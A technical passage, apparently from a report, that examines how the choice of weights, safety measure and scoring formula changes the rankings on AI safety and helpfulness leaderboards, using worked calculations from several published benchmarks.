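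Saint-Hilary lists one more restriction: the benefit weights must add up to one half, and so must the risk weights, but the weights within each group can vary. If helpfulness gets exactly half the weight, Claude-4.5 ranks first in 59% of the remaining weightings, GPT-4o in 41%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in none.

Evaluators can also write weight profiles for particular users, as Deniz and colleagues did with six weight vectors for settings such as healthcare and code assistance. A profile is easy to understand and criticise. But it is a single set of weights, so an evaluator who is unsure of it still has to decide how wide a range of nearby weights to test.

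Another approach starts with judgements about models instead of weights. Arcidiacono and colleagues ask a decision maker to compare a few familiar options. If a user says that GPT-5 is better for their purposes than GPT-4o, the analyst can discard every weighting that ranks GPT-4o above GPT-5. That leaves 55% of the triangle, and Claude-4.5 ranks first in 91% of that region. The opposite preference leaves the other 45% of the triangle, and Claude-4.5 ranks first in only 20% of that region, while GPT-4o ranks first in 75%.

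Arcidiacono and colleagues assign each sampled weight vector a probability rather than only discarding some. They use the stated comparisons to find a reference vector, and a vector's probability falls with its distance from that reference. They choose the rate of decrease that makes the stated comparisons most probable. An earlier method of this type had no such rule and could give two nearly identical weight vectors very different probabilities.

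For a leaderboard, users' opinions of models may reflect things outside the criteria, such as price or writing style. If users liked GPT-4o's prose and it also scored well on privacy, the method would give privacy too high a weight.

These methods can all describe one person or a committee. A public leaderboard has many readers, so its evaluator could instead estimate how their weights vary, as medical researchers do with patients. Tervonen, Pignatti and Postmus (2019), in *From Individual to Population Preferences*, examine the Dirichlet distribution as a model of how preferences differ across a population. *A simulated maximum likelihood procedure for analyzing imprecise trade‐off thresholds* fits such a distribution to multiple myeloma patients' answers about trade-offs between benefits and harms. Each patient's answers are compatible with a region of weights. Earlier studies replaced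 that region with its central point, which can bias the estimate, so the procedure uses the full region. With such a distribution, a model's first-rank index would estimate the share of the surveyed population that should prefer that model.

### The rimonabant case

A European project on drug safety compared four of these approaches on one decision. Rimonabant was a weight-loss drug that European regulators approved in 2006. It left the market by January 2009 because of serious psychiatric side effects. IMI PROTECT compared it with two other weight-loss drugs, sibutramine and orlistat, and with a placebo. The five criteria were substantial weight loss, cholesterol, depression, cardiovascular death and gut symptoms. The researchers ran SMAA with uncertain scores and four kinds of weights:

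| Weights | What the researchers assumed | Sibutramine first | Rimonabant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Any value from 0 to 1 for each criterion | 66% | 30% |
| Range | An interval for each, such as 0.5 to 1 for weight loss and 0.3 to 0.7 for depression | 82% | 18% |
| Rank | Weight loss, cholesterol, depression, cardiovascular death, gut symptoms | 82% | 18% |
| Specific | 0.8 for weight loss, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 for the next three, 0.6 for gut symptoms | 83% | 17% |

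The simulation rescales the weights to sum to 1 in every row. IMI PROTECT's web summary of the case, *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, gives 74% instead of 66% for missing weights and does not explain the difference. Both versions used at least 50,000 draws, so chance is not the reason.

Sibutramine ranks first in all four rows, and the web summary describes the effect of the weights as immaterial in this case, though it warns that the effect could be larger elsewhere. Even with fixed weights, sibutramine ranks first only 83% of the time, and uncertainty about the drugs' effects accounts for all of the other 17%. Replacing ranges with exact weights raised its chance of ranking first by one percentage point, so better clinical data would have helped more.

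The agreement between the last three rows is weaker evidence than it looks. All three sets of weights were hypothetical, and all three gave the most weight to weight loss, the outcome on which sibutramine did best. The sets are also inconsistent, because gut symptoms come last in the rank scenario but have the second-largest of the specific weights. The missing weights don't cover the space evenly either, because the researchers used the rescaling shortcut that favours near-equal weights.

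Real differences of opinion had a larger effect in an earlier part of the same project, which compared rimonabant with a placebo alone. E, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making*, report that team members scored the importance of each criterion from 0 to 10. Physicians and regulators supplied one set of weights, and statisticians stood in for the general public. With the statisticians' weights, rimonabant ranked first, and moderate changes to the weights did not alter that. With the regulators' weights, a small change could alter the preferred treatment. The respondents were colleagues on one project, so the result is weak evidence about regulators or the public at large, but it does show that the robustness of a ranking can depend on whose weights are used, even when the data are the same.

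Sibutramine ranked first under every kind of weight in the test, but regulators later recommended withdrawing it too, because of cardiovascular risk.

### Wide sets and narrow sets

A wide set is defensible because the evaluator doesn't know who will read the leaderboard and has no authority to declare their values unreasonable. If the company that handles customer records has weights of (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), a minimum of 0.2 on every criterion excludes it. The 97% for Claude-4.5 is high partly because the minimum excludes users like this. A wide set is also harder to tune, since the evaluator has fewer limits to adjust after seeing the results.

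A wide set, however, includes many weightings that nobody holds. In 53% of uniform draws over nine criteria, at least one criterion gets less than 1% of the weight. Few people would build or consult a nine-part safety leaderboard if they thought one of its parts was worth almost nothing. If weightings like these cause most of the reversals, the test makes the ranking look more fragile than it is for actual readers.

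Some conclusions hold regardless of which weightings count as plausible. A model that never ranks first in a wide set of weightings cannot rank first in a narrower set inside it, and a model that always ranks first in the wide set also does so in the narrower one. Grok 4 and GPT-120B, for example, cannot rank first under any weights on these three criteria, so narrowing the set cannot change their result. If a model ranks first under only some weightings, narrowing the set can raise or lower the share in which it ranks first, as restricting the weights to particular orders of importance did for Claude-4.5.

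A wide set of weightings is right for claims that something can never happen. For percentages, a narrower set is better if the evaluator has evidence about users' priorities. Ideally, the evaluator fixes the limits before computing any ranking. Without such evidence, the limits are a value judgement, like the weights themselves. The scores can't determine whether the minimum should be 0.15 or 0.20, but Claude-4.5's share is 80% with a minimum of 0.15 and 97% with a minimum of 0.20.

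## What have weight tests on AI leaderboards found?

Deniz and colleagues reranked the 15 best models on their own leaderboard with six weight vectors, one with equal weights and five written for particular uses. They also reranked all the models with 10,000 random weight vectors. Besides the four criteria in the worked example, the leaderboard scores fairness, hallucination, the security of generated code, and two kinds of robustness. The robustness scores measure whether a model is misled by deliberately altered wording (adversarial robustness) or by unusual styles and typos (out-of-distribution robustness).

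| Use | Criteria with extra weight | First | Second | Rank of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | GPT-5, 81.8 | Gemini 3, 80.6 | 7 |
| Healthcare | Hallucination, privacy, safety | Claude-4.5, 81.6 | GPT-5, 81.2 | 3 |
| Code assistant | Code security, adversarial robustness, jailbreak resistance | GPT-5, 82.2 | Claude-4.5, 79.8 | 14 |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, over-refusal, out-of-distribution robustness | Gemini 3, 83.5 | GPT-5, 82.1 | 5 |
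| Content moderator | Safety alignment, jailbreak resistance, over-refusal | GPT-5, 86.0 | Claude-4.5, 85.4 | 12 |
| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o, 80.3 | Gemini 3, 78.2 | 1 |

Four models lead at least one ranking. GPT-4o moves 13 places between its best and worst ranks, and the average model moves 6.2. GPT-5 and Grok 4 move the least, at most two places each.

GPT-4o moves so far mainly because its privacy score is very high and its jailbreak score is very low. The largest swing on the leaderboard therefore comes more from a gap between two kinds of safety score than from a gap between safety and helpfulness.

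Agreement also varies widely between pairs of the six rankings, whose mean tau is 0.455. Tau recomputed from the published ranks is 0.79 for healthcare and research, 0.77 for code assistant and content moderator, and −0.01 for code assistant and research. The last two rankings are almost uncorrelated because they put 53 of the 105 pairs of models in opposite orders.

Deniz and colleagues call their weights one reasonable version, based on regulatory and operational guidelines. They describe what each set of weights emphasizes but do not publish the numbers. A reader could estimate the nine weights for each use from its 15 published scores, since each score gives one equation.

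The results from randomly drawn weights look more reassuring. Across all the models, the mean tau between a ranking with random weights and the equal-weight ranking is 0.775, so about 11% of model pairs switch order. One of the top four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3, Google's Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5) ranks first in 82% of draws, although eight models rank first at least once.

The 0.775 and the 0.455 are not comparable because the 0.775 compares each random ranking of all the models with the equal-weight ranking, while the 0.455 compares the six rankings of the top 15 with one another. This change of comparison accounts for part of the difference, since the five specialised rankings have a mean tau of 0.57 with the equal-weight ranking on the top 15. The rest comes from the wider range of models and from how the weights were chosen.

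Deniz and colleagues conclude that models mostly stay in the same broad tier when the weights change, but that their order within a tier is not robust. That seems right for the list as a whole but too strong for the top. When weights are drawn at random, on average only 67% of the equal-weight top five stay in the top five, so a tier of five loses between one and two models.

### Giving helpfulness a larger share

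Over-refusal is one of nine criteria, so it seldom gets much weight in the uniform draws. A more direct test of safety against helpfulness gives over-refusal a weight w and divides the rest equally among the other eight. Deniz and colleagues did not run this test, but it can be run using their published scores for the top 15.

GPT-5 scores 87.9 on over-refusal and Gemini 3 scores 94.4. On the other eight criteria, GPT-5 averages 81.1 and Gemini 3 averages 78.9. The two models therefore tie when over-refusal has 2.2/(2.2 + 6.5) ≈ 0.25 of the total weight. GPT-5 ranks first below that weight and Gemini 3 ranks first above it. No other model in the top 15 leads at any weight below 1.

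GPT-5 has a better over-refusal score than Claude-4.5 and a better average on the eight criteria, so Claude-4.5 never ranks first, however those two scores are weighted. Claude-4.5 does better on jailbreak resistance and privacy, but these leads are smaller than its combined deficits on the rest of the eight, which include adversarial robustness, code security and fairness. It beats GPT-5 when jailbreak resistance and over-refusal are the only criteria and count equally. A user who cares particularly about jailbreaks would not see this from a single average of eight criteria.

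The order below first place depends much more on the weights. Raising the weight on over-refusal from one ninth to one half reverses the order of 29 of the 105 pairs of models, about as many as switching between two of the six published rankings does on average. GPT-4o rises from seventh to second, while GPT-120B, which refuses many harmless requests, drops from sixth to thirteenth.

### A leader that changes although the criteria agree

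Safety and helpfulness conflict, so we should expect rankings that combine them to change somewhat with the weights. But the top-ranked model can also change often when the criteria mostly agree. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, where the model-hosting company Hugging Face scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover following instructions, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge, but not safety.

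Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 weight vectors from a Dirichlet distribution and repeated the test with different values of its parameter α. The middle column below is a fresh calculation of the standard deviation of each weight around its average of 16.7%:

| α | Typical deviation of a weight, in percentage points | Draws in which the leader changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 63% |
| 1 | 14 | 38% |
| 5 | 7 | 19% |
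| 10 | 5 | 12% |

When weights are drawn uniformly (α = 1), 23 different models reach first place. Even at α = 10, where a typical weight is about 12% to 21%, roughly one draw in eight changes the leader. The model that leads with equal weights ranks only 441st in mathematics.

Scores on the six benchmarks are all positively correlated with one another. The rank correlation between BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, is 0.96. When benchmarks agree this well, most pairs of models should keep their order when the weights change, and other results from Sha and Zhao suggest that they do. Removing MMLU-Pro is the same as setting its weight to zero and raising the other five to 20% each. The tau between the old and new rankings is 0.946, so fewer than 3% of pairs reverse, and nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. However, the leader drops to fourth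 place, and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places.

The likely reason is the number of models. The list has 4,576, many of them variants of the same few model families, and the ones near the top have almost the same average, so a small change in the weights is enough to reorder them. When averages are this close, a change of leader does not matter much to someone choosing a model, since the old leader is probably still a good choice, but it matters more to a developer who wants to advertise first place.

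Larger changes affect more than the top-ranked model. When Sha and Zhao kept only three benchmarks, chosen because they were relatively independent of one another, tau fell to 0.837 and only five of the original top ten models remained in the top ten.

### Leaders that almost no weights can displace

First place is much safer when one competitor is best, or nearly best, on every criterion. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found this for safety judges, which are models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether they complied with a written safety policy. Their composite score is

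score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × E + 0.3 × D + 0.3 × U), with a minimum of 0

E is the share of verdicts that change when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning, minus the share that change when the judge runs again with the same wording. D is the share of changes that go in the wrong direction when a lenient policy replaces a strict one. U is the share of a judge's changed verdicts that come from harmless rewording of the policy in clear-cut cases. Lower values are better for all three.

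| Judge | E | D | U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 0.8% | 18% | 0.70 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 3.6% | 0% | 31% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 0% | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.6% to 26.6% | 0% | 29% | 0.41 to 0.03 |

Weng and colleagues drew 2,000 uniform weight vectors and report that GPT-5.4-mini came first in essentially every one. They say this is because it has the lowest value on all three components, but it does not have the lowest D. One of its 123 changed verdicts went in the wrong direction, while the other three judges had none. GPT-5.4-mini would therefore lose if D had nearly all the weight. Based on the rounded values, this happens in about 1.5% of the triangle of possible weights, which is consistent with the simulation.

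GPT-5.4-mini's near-dominance depends on which judges are on the list. Weng and colleagues also scored a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not include it in the weight test. Its U is 31% and its D is zero. Its E also counts as zero, because rewording changed its verdicts less often than repetition did. Adding it to the list would reduce GPT-5.4-mini's share of first places from about 98.5% to about 87%.

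Last place is less certain because Gemini-3-Flash sometimes returned answers that the software could not read, and its rank depends on how these failures are counted. It scores below DeepSeek-V3.2 under about 63% of weightings if each failure counts as a changed verdict, and under about 23% if the failures are left out. Weng and colleagues state in one passage that Gemini-3-Flash is the least reliable judge whichever way the failures are counted, but the top of its range, 0.41, is above DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.28.

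The ranking compares how consistently judges apply a policy. It does not compare safety with helpfulness.

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) report that the ranking of seven models on their benchmark, *StoreBench*, is stable under alternative weightings. The models managed a simulated online clothing store for 30 to 45 days at a time. The combined score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity (the share of working periods the model attended).

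Their component scores explain why:

| Model | Business | Reliability | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |

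Every model scored 1.000 for continuity, so the weight on it cannot affect the order. The business and reliability scores rank the models in the same order, except for one pair, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of the other 20 pairs, one model scores at least as high as the other on every measure, so no test of weights could have found a reversal.

In the remaining pair, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads by 0.042 on business and trails by 0.080 on reliability. It ranks higher only if business has more than 1.9 times the weight of reliability. The published weights meet this condition, with a ratio of 3.5, but only 34% of all weightings do.

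The more prominent comparison between models and human experts is more sensitive to the weights. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also had people with e-commerce experience run the store, and report that these experts outscored every model, 0.708 to 0.700 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The experts did better on reliability (0.944) and slightly worse on business (0.599). Moving ten percentage points of weight from reliability to business puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro ahead, 0.676 to 0.674. Even if the ranking of models is stable, other comparisons that use the same composite may not be.

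### Testing a few rules by hand

A test can also look stable because it covers only a small part of the weight space. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, measured whether eight models report other people's views when asked for expert opinion and take a position when asked for their own. They combined three measures:

- the increase in first-person wording such as "I think", with a weight of 0.20
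- the increase in sentences that commit to a view, with a weight of 0.50
- how much the content of an answer changes when the question asks for expert opinion instead of the model's own take, with a weight of 0.30

The benchmark then multiplied the result by up to 1.25 for models whose position stayed consistent across phrasings. According to the paper, a higher score is not always better, because a medical system should not volunteer opinions. The benchmark does not measure safety or helpfulness.

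Liu and Ren recomputed the ranking with six other composite rules. Four used different weights, one dropped the consistency multiplier, and one rescaled the third measure. The lowest tau with the published ranking was 0.857, so at most two of the 28 pairs of models reversed. They report agreement of at least 0.79, but that figure comes from ranking the models by one measure alone. The same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom throughout.

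DeepSeek-V3.2 also came first under all six rules, ahead of Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and Gemma-3-27B, Google's small open model. Liu and Ren still decline to name a winner, and a break-even calculation supports that decision. Gemma-3-27B is slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on the first two measures and clearly worse on the third, where it scores 0.855 against 1.000. If the weights on the first two measures stay at a ratio of 2 to 5, Gemma-3-27B overtakes DeepSeek-V3.2 when the third has less than about 17% of the weight, which is just below the 20% to 40% range that Liu and Ren tried.

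They had good reason to try a low weight on that measure, because it compares a different pair of questions from the other two. They list this as a flaw and suggest reporting the measure separately. When its weight is zero, Gemma-3-27B leads.

### Building a ranking from the draws

National rankings of AI capacity raise the same problem. Tortoise, a British media company, publishes the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries on seven dimensions, including research, infrastructure and government strategy. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applied SMAA to the 2023 edition. The study addresses two issues that also arise in model leaderboards, though it does not weigh safety against helpfulness.

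Some of the dimensions are correlated, so a weighted sum can count the same underlying strength twice. Campello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Choquet integral, a scoring rule that allows for overlap. For two criteria that overlap by an amount r, and whose overall importance is φ₁ and φ₂, the rule is

S = r × max(s₁, s₂) + (φ₁ − r/2)s₁ + (φ₂ − r/2)s₂

With r = 0, the rule is an ordinary weighted sum. If both criteria have an importance of 0.5 and r is 0.4, a country with scores of 80 and 40 gets 68, and one with 60 and 60 gets 60. A weighted sum would give both 60. Under the rule, a second high score on an overlapping criterion counts as partly redundant. Campello and colleagues set the overlaps from the correlations in the data, so adding or removing countries could change them.

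They also replaced the fixed weights with a vote, the Condorcet method, which ranks one country above another if it wins under more than half of the sampled weightings. For the four models in the worked example, this method gives the same order as expected rank: Claude-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3. But with the Condorcet method, unlike with expected rank, adding DeepSeek-R1 cannot put GPT-4o above GPT-5, because a new model does not affect their direct comparison.

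Campello and colleagues report that their rankings stay close to those produced by varying the weights, and they call their rankings more robust for that reason. This is weak evidence, since a ranking built from the sampled weightings should resemble the rankings those weightings produce.

### The six tests side by side

| Study | What it ranks | Weightings tested | Result | Safety against helpfulness? |
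|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deniz and colleagues | 121 models | Six chosen vectors and 10,000 random ones | Four leaders with the chosen vectors, eight with the random ones | Partly: one criterion in nine |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 models | 10,000 random vectors, with different values of α | Leader changes in 12% to 63% of draws | No: capabilities only |
| Weng and colleagues | Four safety judges | 2,000 random vectors | First place almost fixed, last place not | No: consistency of verdicts |
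| Liu and Ren | Eight models | Six alternative composite rules | Same leader, at most two of 28 pairs reverse | No: willingness to take a position |
| Raghuvanshi and colleagues | Seven models | Alternative weightings | Stable, and 20 of 21 pairs cannot reverse | No: running a shop |
| Campello and colleagues | 62 countries | Random vectors with two scoring rules | Condorcet ranking close to the sampled ones | No: national AI capacity |

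Of the six studies, only the one by Deniz and colleagues scores both willingness to answer harmless requests and resistance to misuse, and none varied a single weight that sets the balance between safety and helpfulness. The evidence on how leaderboards combining the two behave therefore comes mostly from one set of scores and from analogy with other kinds of ranking.

The results column also mixes different measures. Sha and Zhao count how often the leader changes, Liu and Ren count reversed pairs, and Deniz and colleagues report how often a group of four holds first place. A ranking with a lower figure than another is therefore not necessarily more robust.

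### Why neighbours swap and distant models do not

Deniz and colleagues' distinction between stable tiers and unstable neighbours recurs in several of these studies. Their published ranks allow a direct check. The table below takes the 105 pairs among the top 15, groups them by how far apart the two models are in the equal-weight ranking, and counts how often the five specialised rankings reverse them:

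| Places apart with equal weights | Comparisons | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 40% |
| 2 to 4 | 180 | 32% |
| 5 to 9 | 200 | 14% |
| 10 to 14 | 75 | 0% |

When the weights change, two in five pairs of neighbouring models swap order, but models ten or more places apart never do. Reversals become gradually less common as the gap in rank widens. The equal-weight scores fall by only 6.8 points from first place to fifteenth, in small steps, so any line between an upper and a lower tier would be arbitrary.

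The trend occurs because the weights must change more to produce a tie when the gap between two models' combined scores is larger. Rankings are also more stable when the criteria are correlated, because there are fewer pairs in which each model beats the other on at least one criterion.

The pattern does not hold in every case. GPT-4o moves across almost the whole top 15 because its leads and deficits on single criteria are large enough to outweigh a moderate gap in the average. In StoreBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 rank next to each other with similar scores, but no weights can reverse their order. The leader among the safety judges is unusually secure, although the last two places fit the pattern. Liu and Ren's results also fit the pattern, since their top three models are within 0.024 of one another, the fourth is 0.091 further down, and the only reversal that affects first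 place is within the top three.

The choice of models can also affect how much the criteria conflict. Sha and Zhao found that scores in mathematics and multistep reasoning have a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known ones. They attribute much of the difference to size, since larger models are generally better at both and the group of 188 has a different mix of sizes. A leaderboard's criteria can therefore look compatible across the full list but conflict among the models a reader is choosing between.

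Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on what a composite can do when two criteria conflict. If both scores have the same spread and their correlation is ρ, the best weighted sum for representing both has equal weights, and its correlation with each criterion is

√((1 + ρ)/2)

If two standardized criteria have a correlation of −0.64, an equally weighted composite has a correlation of 0.42 with each. Any other positive weights bring the composite closer to one criterion and move it further from the other, so 0.42 is the ceiling for the lower of the two correlations. Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between jailbreak resistance and over-refusal, which gives a ceiling of 0.55. The ceiling would be 0.71 if the two criteria were unrelated, and it is 0.99 for the nearly identical BBH and MMLU-Pro. Across the models that Deniz and colleagues tested, a single score for safety and helpfulness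 is therefore a poor summary of at least one of them, whatever weights the evaluator chooses.

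## Do the weights matter more than the evaluator's other choices?

Before setting any weights, an evaluator decides which tests measure safety, how many prompts of each kind they contain, what counts as a harmful answer, and how to combine the results. Any of these decisions can change the models' ranking. This section compares their effects with that of the weights for the six models, using over-refusal as the helpfulness criterion throughout. The results are new calculations from the published scores.

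### Which test stands for safety

Deniz and colleagues report two scores that could each reasonably carry the label "safety": jailbreak resistance, which uses disguised or manipulative requests, and safety alignment, which mostly uses open ones. Averaging each with over-refusal, at equal weights, gives very different rankings:

| Model | With jailbreak resistance | Rank | With safety alignment | Rank |
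|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 90.40 | 1 | 89.65 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 89.05 | 2 | 91.75 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 82.35 | 3 | 93.80 | 2 |
| GPT-120B | 82.15 | 4 | 85.30 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 80.75 | 5 | 92.65 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.90 | 6 | 95.95 | 1 |

GPT-4o moves from last to first, and 11 of the 15 pairs of models swap order. It scores 97.5 on safety alignment but only 51.4 on jailbreak resistance, so its safety depends on whether the user tries to disguise the request.

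GPT-4o ranks first at almost every weighting when safety alignment is the safety measure. It dominates every model except GPT-120B, which scores 0.7 points higher on safety alignment but 22 points lower on over-refusal. GPT-120B overtakes it only when safety has more than 22/22.7 = 0.97 of the weight. The rest of the order also stays the same for every safety weight from just above 0 to 0.616, while the order based on jailbreak scores changes 11 times in that range. The six models have such similar safety alignment scores that over-refusal scores determine most of the ranking.

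Choosing one measure amounts to giving the other a weight of zero, so the choice of measure and the choice of weights are not entirely separate. Suppose over-refusal keeps half the weight, and the evaluator divides the safety half between the two measures. The leader then depends on how much of that half goes to jailbreak resistance:

| Jailbreak resistance's share of the safety half | Leader |
|---|---|
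| Below 19% | GPT-4o |
| 19% to 23% | Gemini 3 |
| 23% to 61% | GPT-5 |
| Above 61% | Claude-4.5 |

Any of four models can rank first, even though safety and helpfulness have equal weight in every row. An evaluator who varied only those two weights would miss this.

The right measure depends partly on who the users are. A public chatbot will attract people who try to break it, which makes jailbreak resistance the more relevant score, while a tool for a company's own staff may rarely face a disguised request. An evaluator who measures jailbreak resistance must still choose which attacks to include. Within the jailbreak tests, Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories of attack, so a leaderboard that used only ciphers could rank models differently from one that used only role-play.

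### Averages and distances

The weighted sum lets a very high score on one criterion make up for a low score on the other. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, wanted a score that rewards balance instead. Their leaderboard rated 26 language models for safety and capability. Capability there means general performance, and over-refusal tests form part of the safety score. With both scores, x and y, on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined score is

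L = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2)

Li and colleagues measure a model's distance from (1, 1), the point where both scores are perfect. They compare this measure with the simple average and the root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2), and choose it because raising one score alone improves the combined result less than raising both.

The effect of balance is easier to see in another form. Let m be the model's average shortfall from 1, and let h be half the difference between its two scores. Then

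L = 1 − √(m² + h²)

When the two scores are equal, h is zero and L is their average. As the scores move apart, L falls below the average. The root mean square is the square root of the sum of h² and the squared average, so imbalance raises it slightly above the average.

The same formula can combine over-refusal with jailbreak resistance. On the 0 to 100 scale, GPT-5 falls short by 12.1 and 9.8 points, and Claude-4.5 by 17.7 and 1.5. Their distances from (100, 100) are

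GPT-5: √(12.1² + 9.8²) = 15.6

Claude-4.5: √(17.7² + 1.5²) = 17.8

GPT-5 ranks first because it is closer to the ideal point, although Claude-4.5 has the higher average. The Libra score is 100 minus the distance divided by √2, which gives 89.0 for GPT-5 and 87.4 for Claude-4.5. Imbalance between safety and helpfulness lowers Claude-4.5's score three points below its average and barely lowers GPT-5's.

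For any one pair of models, ranking by the distance gives the same order as a weighted sum in which each criterion's weight is proportional to the two models' combined shortfall on it. GPT-5 and Claude-4.5 together fall short by 29.8 points on over-refusal and 11.3 on jailbreak resistance, so the implied weight on jailbreak resistance is 11.3/41.1 = 27%. GPT-5 wins because this is below the pair's break-even weight of 40%. Other pairs have different shortfalls and therefore different implied weights.

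An evaluator can also put explicit weights on the two squared shortfalls. Claude-4.5 then overtakes GPT-5 when jailbreak resistance has more than 64% of the weight, compared with 40% for the weighted sum. A statement such as "the order holds up to a weight of 0.6" therefore means little without the formula.

The argument for using a distance is that a model with one serious weakness may be unfit for use however good its other score is. The main drawback is that the ranking depends on how hard the tests are. If harder tests took 30 points off both scores of both models, their order under the weighted sum would not change, but their distances would become 57.9 for GPT-5 and 57.2 for Claude-4.5, putting Claude-4.5 first. This is because the distance gives most of its weight to the criterion with the larger shortfall, and adding 30 points to every shortfall makes them proportionally closer.

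Across all six models, replacing the average with the distance reverses the order of three of the 15 pairs. Moving the weight on jailbreak resistance from 0.25 to 0.75 reverses six, and changing the safety measure at equal weights reverses 11. Changing the formula reverses the fewest pairs, but it still changes which model ranks first. It cannot reverse dominated pairs, because lowering either shortfall always reduces the distance.

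### How much of a rank each choice explains

Counting reversed pairs compares one change with another, but the choices also interact, since the weight matters more with one safety measure than with the other. Statisticians use variance-based sensitivity indices to separate these effects. Let Y be a model's rank, and treat the evaluator's choices as inputs that vary independently. The first-order index of input i is

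Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ])/Var(Y)

The numerator takes the average rank at each setting of input i, with the other inputs varying, and measures how much those averages differ. The index is the share of the variance in rank that input i explains alone. The total-effect index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)]/Var(Y)

The total effect of input i is how much the model's rank varies when only input i changes, averaged over the settings of the other inputs. It includes the effect of input i alone and its interactions with the other inputs. A total effect of zero means that changing input i does not change the model's rank at any of the settings tested.

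Take two inputs with two equally likely settings each. The safety measure is either jailbreak resistance or safety alignment, and the weight on it is either 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o's ranks are:

| Safety measure | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Safety alignment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 |

The four ranks have a variance of 5.1875. The two row averages, 5.5 and 1, have a variance of 5.0625, so the measure's first-order index is 5.0625/5.1875 = 0.976. The two column averages, 3 and 3.5, have a variance of 0.0625, so the weight's first-order index is 0.012. The remaining 0.012 is their interaction, because the weight changes the rank only when the measure is jailbreak resistance. Adding the interaction to each index gives total effects of 0.988 for the measure and 0.024 for the weight.

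The choice of measure therefore explains about 98% of the variance in GPT-4o's rank, and the weight explains about 1%. This is a result for one model in one dataset, and GPT-4o is an extreme case. The same calculation gives quite different results for some of the others:

| Model | Ranks with jailbreak resistance (0.25, 0.75) | Ranks with safety alignment (0.25, 0.75) | Measure alone | Weight alone | Interaction |
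|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5, 6 | 1, 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude-4.5 | 3, 1 | 5, 5 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 2 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-120B | 6, 3 | 6, 6 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 | 2, 5 | 2, 4 | 4% | 93% | 4% |

The safety weight explains nearly all the variation in Gemini 3's rank. Gemini 3 has the joint-best over-refusal score but is weak on both safety measures, so it drops when safety counts for more, whichever measure the evaluator uses. For GPT-5, the total effect is necessary because the weight's first-order index is zero even though the weight changes the model's rank. A higher weight lowers GPT-5 by one place if the safety measure is jailbreak resistance and raises it by one place if the measure is safety alignment, so its average rank stays the same. The total effect includes this interaction and is 20%.

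Across all six models, the choice of measure accounts for 72% of the summed variance, the weight for 19% and their interaction for 9%. In this small test, the choice of measure matters more than the weight for most models, but not all.

These shares also depend on the settings. If the two weights were 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0.25 and 0.75, GPT-4o's ranks would be 2, 6, 1 and 1. The measure would then explain 53% of the variance, the weight 24% and their interaction 24%. An evaluator could make the weights look unimportant by varying them less, so a sensitivity index means little without the range of weights tested.

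With many inputs or many settings, simulation is easier than a complete table. The analyst draws all the choices at random, records the rank, redraws only one choice, and records the rank again. Half the average squared change in rank, divided by the variance of the rank, estimates that choice's total effect. Rank may not be the best output, because variance treats a move from fifth to sixth the same as a move from first to second. A reader who only cares which model wins could instead use an output coded as 1 if the model ranks first and 0 otherwise.

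### The mix of prompts is a hidden weight

A benchmark can combine safety and helpfulness without an explicit weight. Suppose it contains H harmful prompts and B harmless ones and gives one point for every appropriate response, meaning a refusal in the first case and an answer in the second. The overall score is then

score = H/(H + B) × safety rate + B/(H + B) × helpfulness rate

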